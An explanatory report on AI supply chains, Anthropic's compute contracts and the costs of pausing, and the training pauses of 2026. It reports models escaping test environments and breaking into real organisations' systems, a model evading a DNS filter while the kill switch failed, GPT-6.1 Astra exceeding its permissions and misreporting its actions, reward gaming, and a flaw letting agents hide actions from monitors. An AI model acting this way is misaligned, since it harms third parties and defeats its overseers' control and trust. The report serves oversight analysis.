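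Companies can also shift responsibility to one another. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a guest commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou writes that customers may lack the contractual power or technical insight to demand changes. Suppliers can reasonably answer that they are one link in a longer chain. It is often hard to prove them wrong because training blends everyone's contributions. A developer can't easily trace a model's behaviour to one contractor's data, or remove that data from the finished model while keeping the rest in service.

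The company that can repair a fault may be out of the regulator's reach. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a hospital that buys software to look for signs of cancer in X-rays. The software includes another company's voice recognition model for dictating doctors' comments. If the voice model starts to mishear the doctors, the hospital can stop using the software, and British regulators can deal with the hospital and the software's developer. But only the maker of the voice model can repair it, and that company may be abroad.

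Brown proposes four principles for assigning duties: transparency (information has to flow along the chain), incentivisation (companies need a reason to act on it), efficacy (duties should go to those who can do something about the risk) and accountability (somebody must answer for the outcome). He wants regulators to require channels through which a company close to the users can report a fault to the supplier that can fix it.

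A regulator can sometimes act against a foreign developer that has users in its country. Brown mentions that Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the American developer of the chatbot Replika from processing Italian users' personal data because of risks to children and other vulnerable people. Such an order can restrict a service in one country while leaving it available in others.

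*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates those affected, and prevention reduces the harm before it occurs. Under these definitions, withdrawing a released model is recourse, while blocking its training or release is prevention. Different companies may be able to provide each response. In Brown's example, the hospital can provide recourse by switching off the software, but it depends on the maker of the voice model for repair. A compute provider can also offer recourse but not repair.

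Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues also consider market structure, applying their four types to a healthcare product under vertical integration (where one company owns several stages of the chain), horizontal integration and free competition. If a single organisation controls every component, its own teams can deal with a fault without negotiating with outsiders. In a more divided market, a customer can in theory switch to another model, but switching can be expensive if the customer has built its application around the peculiarities of the old one.

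### How a duty on one company changes another's effort

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how holding the company closest to the user responsible for safety can make products less safe, even though that company knows best how people use the product.

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of two companies.
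2. The developer of a general-purpose model decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
3. A specialist adapts the model for a particular market, improves its safety and performance further, and sells the product.
4. The two companies share the revenue in a fixed proportion.

They say a rule backfires if it makes the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. They prove that, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue, there is a minimum safety requirement for the specialist that backfires. This minimum is always below the level of safety the companies would have reached on their own.

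An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Without regulation, the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the specialist adds 4, for a total of 10. The regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 8. The developer can now cut its contribution to 3, because the specialist has to add the other 5 to be allowed to sell the product. The specialist adds one unit more than before, but the product's total safety falls from 10 to 8. A minimum of 10 or more could not reduce safety in this way, because any product that met it would be at least as safe as the unregulated one.

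Laufer explains the findings for a general audience in the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If well-chosen duties apply to both companies, each can invest in safety knowing that the other must contribute too. In some versions of the model, such rules improved safety and performance and left both companies better off financially. The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on both kinds of company, though Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Regulators would also find the model hard to apply, because they would have to know how safe products would be without the rule.

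The model covers a developer and its customer, but not compute providers or testers. A similar effect could conceivably occur if governments made those companies responsible for catching dangerous models. A developer might then spend less on its own checks because it expected them to find the problems.

### One tester and four developers

Competing developers share outside testers, and in 2026 an error at one tester affected four developers. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, runs simulations to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Its test environments should have had no connection to the internet, but some did. During the tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations. These incidents were separate from the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

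Anthropic found its cases when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Six runs had reached three organisations in total, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had previously known about the open connection. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta learned of its case from Irregular and made it public the next day.

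Google took much longer to confirm its incidents publicly. They happened in May, and Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after an article in the Wall Street Journal. It said it had seen no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped by itself each time. Google did make sure that the three organisations knew, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

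Meta and OpenAI both attributed the error to Irregular. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its environments had unintentionally provided internet access. A critic quoted by The Record objected that this account gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the corrections, so outsiders could not check it.

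Several parties could have stopped the models. Irregular built the environments and could have disconnected them. The developers could probably have ended the tests if they had been watching, and Anthropic evidently had records detailed enough to find the incidents later. But each company seems to have assumed the isolation worked. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests and no reason to expect them.

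Because the four developers used the same tester, one mistake affected all of them. If a regulator required an outside test before release, a problem at a shared tester could also delay several developers' models at once. Without such a rule, a tester with safety concerns can refuse to continue, but the developer can hire another tester or run the tests itself.

A good supply-chain map might have helped outsiders ask the right questions. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer, when only the other three developers had disclosed incidents. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, likewise covered only those three. Anyone who knew that Google was a customer could have suspected that it was affected too, but had no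 way to confirm it.

### What the maps leave out

Supply chain maps show which companies supply which others, but not how quickly a customer could replace a supplier. Cen and colleagues found news connecting Anthropic and Google in 44 of 48 months. Anthropic may be unable to replace Google, or the two companies may just announce deals often. We would need to know how much spare capacity Google's competitors have to tell which is true. The answer will also change over time. In *An Evolving AI Supply Chain*, Mulani (2025) expects more alternatives to appear over the next decade as countries and companies invest in their own hardware and computing.

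It is even harder to learn from a map whether a supplier would refuse a customer. The documents behind the Stanford map mostly concern partnerships, sales and investments, and a company that turns down a customer has little reason to publicise it. The dataset labels relationships that have ended, but Cen and colleagues excluded these from their main analyses. Researchers could search them for suppliers that withdrew over safety, although the public explanation for ending a deal may not be the real one.

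Contract terms are mostly missing too. Cen said in 2025 that confidentiality clauses hid much of what her team sought, and that a company may describe the same deal differently in a press release and a securities filing. Extensive news coverage doesn't necessarily make the terms clear. In February 2026, 31 documents in the dataset covered Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, while another reported that the companies were close to a deal for roughly $20 billion.

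OpenAI's agreement to use posts from the discussion site Reddit shows why such terms can matter. The partnership began in May 2024 and is due to expire in 2027. The map records that Reddit supplies data to OpenAI, but not whether either company could end the agreement early or whether OpenAI could keep using models it had trained on the posts.

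## What contracts and company filings commit developers to

Many of the contract terms missing from supply-chain maps are now public for one developer, Anthropic. It sold shares on the stock market in November 2026, and American law requires a company that does this to publish a prospectus describing its business, debts and risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June, published the prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. A prospectus is more dependable than a press release because investors can sue over misleading statements. However, Anthropic wrote its contract summaries for people who want to know what the company owes, and they contain much less about when a supplier could stop a model.

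### What Anthropic owes each supplier

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit it to a minimum spend, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The terms are in the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). SpaceX instead charges Anthropic a monthly fee to use Nvidia chips.

| Supplier | Sum | Period | Who may end the contract |
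|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No exit right reported |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon commits a material breach and does not remedy it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic, for Microsoft's breach or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
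| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either company, on 90 days' notice, under the original agreement |

Anthropic has to pay the difference if it spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) put the capacity it gets in return at up to five gigawatts, about 200 times the power of the 20,000-chip cluster Amazon had announced by 2024.

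Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has grown fastest. Under the terms in SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the fee was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the agreement's value at nearly $45 billion. By the time journalists saw Anthropic's draft in September, the maximum had risen to $84.5 billion, and the agreements were still largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. The maximum rose again to $120.5 billion in the October prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026.

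Anthropic has further agreements with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and AMD has committed to supply capacity that should exceed $20 billion. Anthropic also has about $161.2 billion of lease obligations for equipment linked to the chip company Broadcom. Neither side can cancel those leases unless the other defaults, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

### Leaving a contract on safety grounds

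None of the exit terms reported from these filings mentions safety. Anthropic may end its contract with Amazon or Microsoft if the supplier fails to do what it promised, but not because Anthropic judges its next model too dangerous to train. If Anthropic chooses to pause, it must still make the minimum payments.

Amazon's position is less clear. If it learned that a Claude model was dangerous and shut down the servers without a contractual right to do so, the shutdown might itself be a material breach. Anthropic could then be free of whatever remained of the $110 billion. The risk of such a loss is one more reason a provider might prefer to act on a regulator's order.

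Suspension is a milder step than termination, and cloud companies' standard terms usually allow it when a customer's activity threatens the security of their service or breaks the law. But a customer the size of Anthropic negotiates its own contract, and the published summaries cover payment and termination, not suspension. We therefore don't know whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft could lawfully suspend Anthropic over a dangerous model, or whether the minimum payment would fall to account for the weeks of suspended service. Those two points would affect a supplier's willingness to act more than anything in the table above.

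SpaceX has the clearest right to withdraw, because the terms in its prospectus let it end the contract without a reason. It could therefore act on a safety concern without having to prove that the concern was justified. Because of the notice period, withdrawal would be useful against a training programme that will take many months, but far too slow against a model that is already causing harm. SpaceX also trains its own Grok models at one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic, so it too would be suspected of acting for competitive reasons.

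The companies could have written contracts that made a safety pause cheaper. A contract could, for example, postpone the minimum payments for a limited time while an independent tester examined a model. The supplier would want a higher price for taking that risk. It might also worry that a customer with falling sales would claim a safety problem to put off paying, which is one reason to leave the decision to an outsider.

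### Why the totals range from $450 billion to $900 billion

The October prospectus left Anthropic's total commitments blank, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and reached very different results. Most of the differences come from which contracts they included. The components of three of the totals can be reconstructed from the published sums, in billions of dollars:

| Contract | Reuters, from the September draft | Fortune, October | Kahawatungu, October |
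|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| SpaceX | 84.5 | 120.5 | 120.5 |
| Nscale and Lambda | not counted | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Broadcom leases | 161.2 | not counted | 161.2 |
| AMD | 20.0 | not counted | not counted |
| Total | 518.2 | 475.9 | 637.1 |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, Fortune, 2026) gives a total of at least $475 billion for cloud compute and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives roughly $637 billion, which includes the Broadcom leases but not the wider range of possible spending.

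The lowest figure, around $450 billion, covers only cloud agreements. The Wall Street Journal published it from a draft, according to the newsletter thezvi. Forlini's range of $542–567 billion combines $417 billion of signed agreements with $125–150 billion for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left the additional chips out of its table of obligations.

MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion mixes firm commitments with possible spending, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns. Kahawatungu's sum plus $150 billion for the later Google chips and $20 billion for AMD also comes to $807 billion, though MarketWatch may have calculated its figure differently.

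*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly later figure of $900.9 billion, plus $150–175 billion of arrangements without a fixed price.

A developer with large total commitments would not necessarily find it hard to stop. Reuters reported that about 80 percent of the $518 billion total was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts in the table make up almost exactly that share. The SpaceX and AMD contracts make up the rest, and Anthropic could get out of most of the SpaceX part within three months. How strongly contracts discourage a pause therefore depends on how much is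 non-cancellable and when it falls due.

Anthropic took on most of these obligations within a year. At the end of 2025 it had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable commitments for hosting and computing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). About half of the $895.4 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic has therefore promised to pay for computers that will run models nobody has designed or tested yet.

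### What a pause would cost

Anthropic's contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion over 120 months, an average of about $0.92 billion a month. Adding SpaceX's original monthly fee of $1.25 billion brings the total to $2.17 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month, so payments under these two contracts alone would have equaled 80 percent of it.

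SpaceX's full fee has since raised the two contracts to about $4.0 billion a month. Revenue has also grown, reaching $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $5.65 billion a month, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, the two contracts equal 71 percent of revenue. Google's and Microsoft's minimums can also be expressed as monthly averages.

| Supplier | Average monthly payment | Share of monthly revenue in the third quarter |
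|---|---|---|
| Google | $1.38 billion | 24% |
| Amazon | $0.92 billion | 16% |
| Microsoft | $0.56 billion | 10% |
| SpaceX, at full capacity | $3.10 billion | 55% |
| All four | $5.96 billion | 105% |

Anthropic owes these payments whether it pauses or not, so they are not part of the cost of a pause. That cost is the revenue it would lose, minus any expenses it could avoid. Anthropic would have to keep paying for most of its computers, but it could end its SpaceX contract. If it gave notice on the first day of a pause, it would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion over the next three months at the full rate, and then nothing.

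This calculation is too pessimistic for a pause in the near future, for several reasons. The cloud companies are paid only as they build and deliver the capacity. Anthropic's total compute bill in the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or $3.3 billion a month, well below the average of $5.96 billion a month for these four suppliers alone. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was arriving late, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft allows it to cancel blocks that have not been delivered.

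Contracts alone would not bankrupt Anthropic if it stopped for a few months. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the following twelve months. It could therefore pay a full year of commitments without earning anything, although it would also have salaries and other bills to pay. The share sale raised about another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

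CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall before the end of 2030. About $378 billion of that falls in the 39 months after the first twelve, an average of $9.7 billion a month. A pause in 2029 would therefore leave Anthropic with much larger bills than a pause today. To afford one, it will need far higher revenue by then, which it can earn only by releasing models that customers want.

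Customers have made much weaker commitments to Anthropic than it has made to its suppliers. Kahn reports that roughly 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue over nine months. If Anthropic took its models offline for a month, some customers would switch to a competitor and might not return, so it could easily lose more than that month's sales.

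### Pausing training or withdrawing one model

Stopping completely would cost the most, but few safety concerns would require it. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and moves them between training, research and serving. If it stopped training a new model, it could use many of the freed chips to answer customers' requests.

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated how Anthropic divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, or at most 27 percent of the total. Free access to Claude took up to another $0.64 billion. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

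Anthropic thus earned almost seven dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute it spent on paying customers. At that rate, moving $1 billion of compute from training to serving customers would bring in nearly $7 billion. The real gain would be much smaller, because the remaining customers may be willing to pay less and some chips may be in the wrong place or poorly suited to serving. But Anthropic says demand exceeds its capacity, so at least some customers are waiting. A pause in training could therefore make the company more profitable for a while.

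A training pause would hurt a developer later, when competitors released better models and customers could leave as quickly as their contracts allowed. Anthropic's prospectus contains an unusually strong version of this worry. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The pressure against a pause seems to come mainly from competition. Long compute contracts add to it indirectly, because a company that falls behind still has to pay for all the capacity it ordered when it expected to be ahead.

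Withdrawing a single model would also cost less than a complete stop. Suppose one model brings in 30 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and customers who account for half of that revenue switch to another Claude model at the same price. Anthropic would lose 15 percent of its revenue, and might recover part of this by using the freed chips to serve waiting customers. The loss would be larger if the dangerous model was what attracted businesses to Claude.

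A pause could affect Anthropic's financing too. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Pausing one model's release wouldn't necessarily delay reaching those targets, but slowing construction of new capacity might. Anthropic therefore has a financial incentive to expand even when it would prefer to wait.

### How scarce compute limits releases

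A developer may finish and test a model but lack the compute to offer it to everyone who wants it. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". It attributes its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so its ability to serve users now depends on forecasts from more than a year ago.

When those forecasts are too low, Anthropic can rent more compute at short notice, but at a much higher price. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute spending. Partly as a result, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The research firm Sacra calculates that revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times compute spending. However, short-term capacity has one safety advantage, because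 a company that wants to pause can stop paying for it sooner.

Chip scarcity also affects which models a developer releases, and to whom. If a developer has enough chips to answer 100 million requests a day with its current model, and a new model needs four times as much compute per request, the same chips can answer only 25 million. Unless customers will pay about four times as much per request, the developer has a commercial reason to limit the new model to a few large clients, ration everyone's use, or wait until it has made the model more efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through both lower prices and better efficiency.

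When a developer limits a model's release, the public may misjudge whether it did so for safety or because it lacked chips. Outsiders could tell if they knew how much computing capacity was idle, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips. A narrow release therefore isn't necessarily evidence that safety outweighed profit.

When computing capacity is scarce, some safety restrictions are less expensive because a developer that refuses a risky customer can sell the same computing time to someone else. Anthropic estimates that customers who were violating its terms of service provided 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue. They probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. At that rate, they would account for $1.7–2.3 billion of $33.24 billion in revenue over nine months. Cutting them off would cost Anthropic far less than that if it could sell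 their computing time to others, but it would first have to identify them.

The same shortage makes it harder to withdraw a widely used model without disrupting its users. Competitors may also lack the chips to serve them, so a model that seems to have many substitutes may have few in practice. A regulator would have to consider how much work the remaining models could take over, and how quickly.

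Safety work also needs compute. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it many times, on the same pool of chips used for training and for paying customers. A shortage of chips could tempt a company to run fewer tests, though a company with a large reserve could less believably blame a shortage. The published accounts combine safety research with other research and internal use, so an investor can't tell whether a shortage led Anthropic to test less.

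### Suppliers that invest, sell and compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, invest in it, compete with it, use its models and handle almost half of its sales. According to a Reuters analysis, Anthropic paid Amazon and Google roughly $351 million in fees in 2025 for sales they handled, or about 16 cents per dollar of those sales.

These arrangements give a cloud company ways to hurt a developer without cutting it off. It could deliver new capacity late, charge more for extra chips or promote its own models to customers who use Claude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that access to compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" and that suppliers may "prioritize their own compute needs". In theory a cloud company could use this power to encourage caution, but Anthropic describes it in the prospectus only as a commercial threat.

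The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) estimates that Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A 1 percent fall in the share price would cost Amazon more than $1 billion, which exceeds Anthropic's average minimum monthly payment to Amazon. News that Amazon had shut down Claude over a safety problem would surely move the price by more than 1 percent.

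When Anthropic listed its shares, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of them. In the earlier calculation, each supplier decides independently whether to refuse. These companies now have a common reason not to, because a refusal by any of them could reduce the value of the others' Anthropic shares. The effect on TSMC is probably small, since it makes chips for almost the whole industry and the $26 billion is divided among six very large companies. The effect is probably stronger for Amazon, which has a much larger stake and has built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models.

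Amazon would also find it costly to replace Anthropic as a customer. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments make up about 19 percent of the future revenue that Amazon's cloud customers have promised it. This was hard to see from Amazon's side because, as capefearadvisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's and Google's filings include their contracts with Anthropic only within larger totals. SpaceX's prospectus, by contrast, names the customer and the fee. A regulator who wants to know which suppliers depend on a developer may learn more from the developer's filings than from the suppliers'.

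Amazon can't use its shares to force Anthropic to stop or release a model. Its stake cannot exceed 12 percent, its shares have no votes, and it has no seat on the board. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors. This structure protects a decision to pause or continue from investors who disagree with it, whether they want faster growth or fear a disaster.

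On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its models were safe, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". As he argued, the money from the share sale makes that promise easier to keep, and Anthropic could evidently afford a pause of several months. But thezvi, though broadly optimistic about the company's finances, thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety, and concludes that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

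Anthropic's safety policy prescribes extra precautions when its models reach certain levels of ability. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic now warns investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Meeting the definition would not automatically require a pause, but it could give Anthropic a reason to delay a model while it puts the precautions in place. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments during that delay.

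### What is known about OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, so there is no public prospectus to provide the figures and terms for a similar table of minimum payments and exit rights. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the listing won't take place in 2026.

Reuters compared Anthropic's $518 billion with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI expects to share the cost of Stargate with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX, so $500 billion is not what OpenAI owes. Companies can also slow or shrink a construction plan more easily than they can leave a non-cancellable contract, unless they have already signed such contracts to carry out the plan.

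How OpenAI compares with Anthropic depends on who bears the risk. If OpenAI's partners own the data centres and OpenAI pays only for what it uses, a pause would mostly hurt the partners, who would have a strong reason to oppose it. If OpenAI has promised minimum payments, it faces the same problem as Anthropic. Either way, its obligations did not prevent it from pausing some of its training in the summer of 2026.

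## Pauses and withheld releases that developers chose in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training several times in 2026, citing their own incidents and tests. No government ordered these pauses, though one did order the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June. The pauses suggest that compute contracts do not force AI developers to keep training.

Most of the pauses interrupted reinforcement learning (RL), a late stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and is rewarded for doing well. This stage is risky because an unfinished model may be running code and using other software. One pause concerned pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

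| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Start date not given |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Customer products | 11 days |
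| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on the underlying model | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | RL in higher-risk environments | RL in other environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic, disclosed 26 October | Pre-training of a new base model | Not reported | More than a month |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

By 20 July, OpenAI had cut off its staff's access to a model meant for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company used those failures to design new tests.

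After its models broke into Hugging Face that month, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case what else could resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, while it strengthened the training environments and expanded its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones remained on hold.

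On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra, its next flagship model, might reach the "critical" level of the company's safety policy. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

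OpenAI restarted the largest RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers a few days later, less than a month after OpenAI slowed its development.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no sum. The new monitoring may eventually be a greater burden than the pause itself. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. On a fixed number of chips, it would therefore take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or one-sixth, which equals two months' use of those chips each year.

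### The eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was training in an environment that should have had no internet access. It found a gap in the filter for the domain name system, which turns web addresses into network addresses, and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

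OpenAI took hours to stop a single run, even though it controlled the model and knew something was wrong. A compute provider could perhaps have disconnected the chips sooner, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to tell it which ones.

OpenAI then paused the rest of its training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether the pause was still in force.

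Training resumed under a tighter restriction. OpenAI now keeps its most advanced models off the internet throughout training, a rule it also described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November.

The escape happened 23 days after OpenAI judged its environments safe enough to restart the largest run. After the July attack, OpenAI had removed many of the connections a model might use to reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. When it later had AI agents attack these services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The August pause was short partly because OpenAI didn't yet know about these weaknesses.

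OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

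### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. But in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model four weeks earlier. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

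The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the user's instructions. OpenAI blocked the release but intends to keep refining the underlying model while it investigates what went wrong, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the revenue from a model it had already used compute to train. But business customers presumably don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. Withholding a model that customers liked but that endangered other people would be more impressive.

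GPT-6 Astra came closer to that test. OpenAI delayed it for a few weeks, then released it but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The restriction let OpenAI earn money from the model's other abilities.

OpenAI also had other products to sell. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Both launches came during the September training pause.

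### Anthropic's pauses

When OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Thirteen days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. That pause had probably begun before its statement to Axios. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause in training.

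Anthropic's pauses were a response to the intrusions during Irregular's tests and to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In that test, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its environments.

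Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own. By 31 August, both kinds of test were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed, according to its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring software.

Anthropic had already slowed parts of its work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to collect rewards without properly doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because its staff were adding new ones faster than they could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. Training could presumably continue in the other environments.

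Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Postponing new features probably cost the company some sales, but its existing products remained available.

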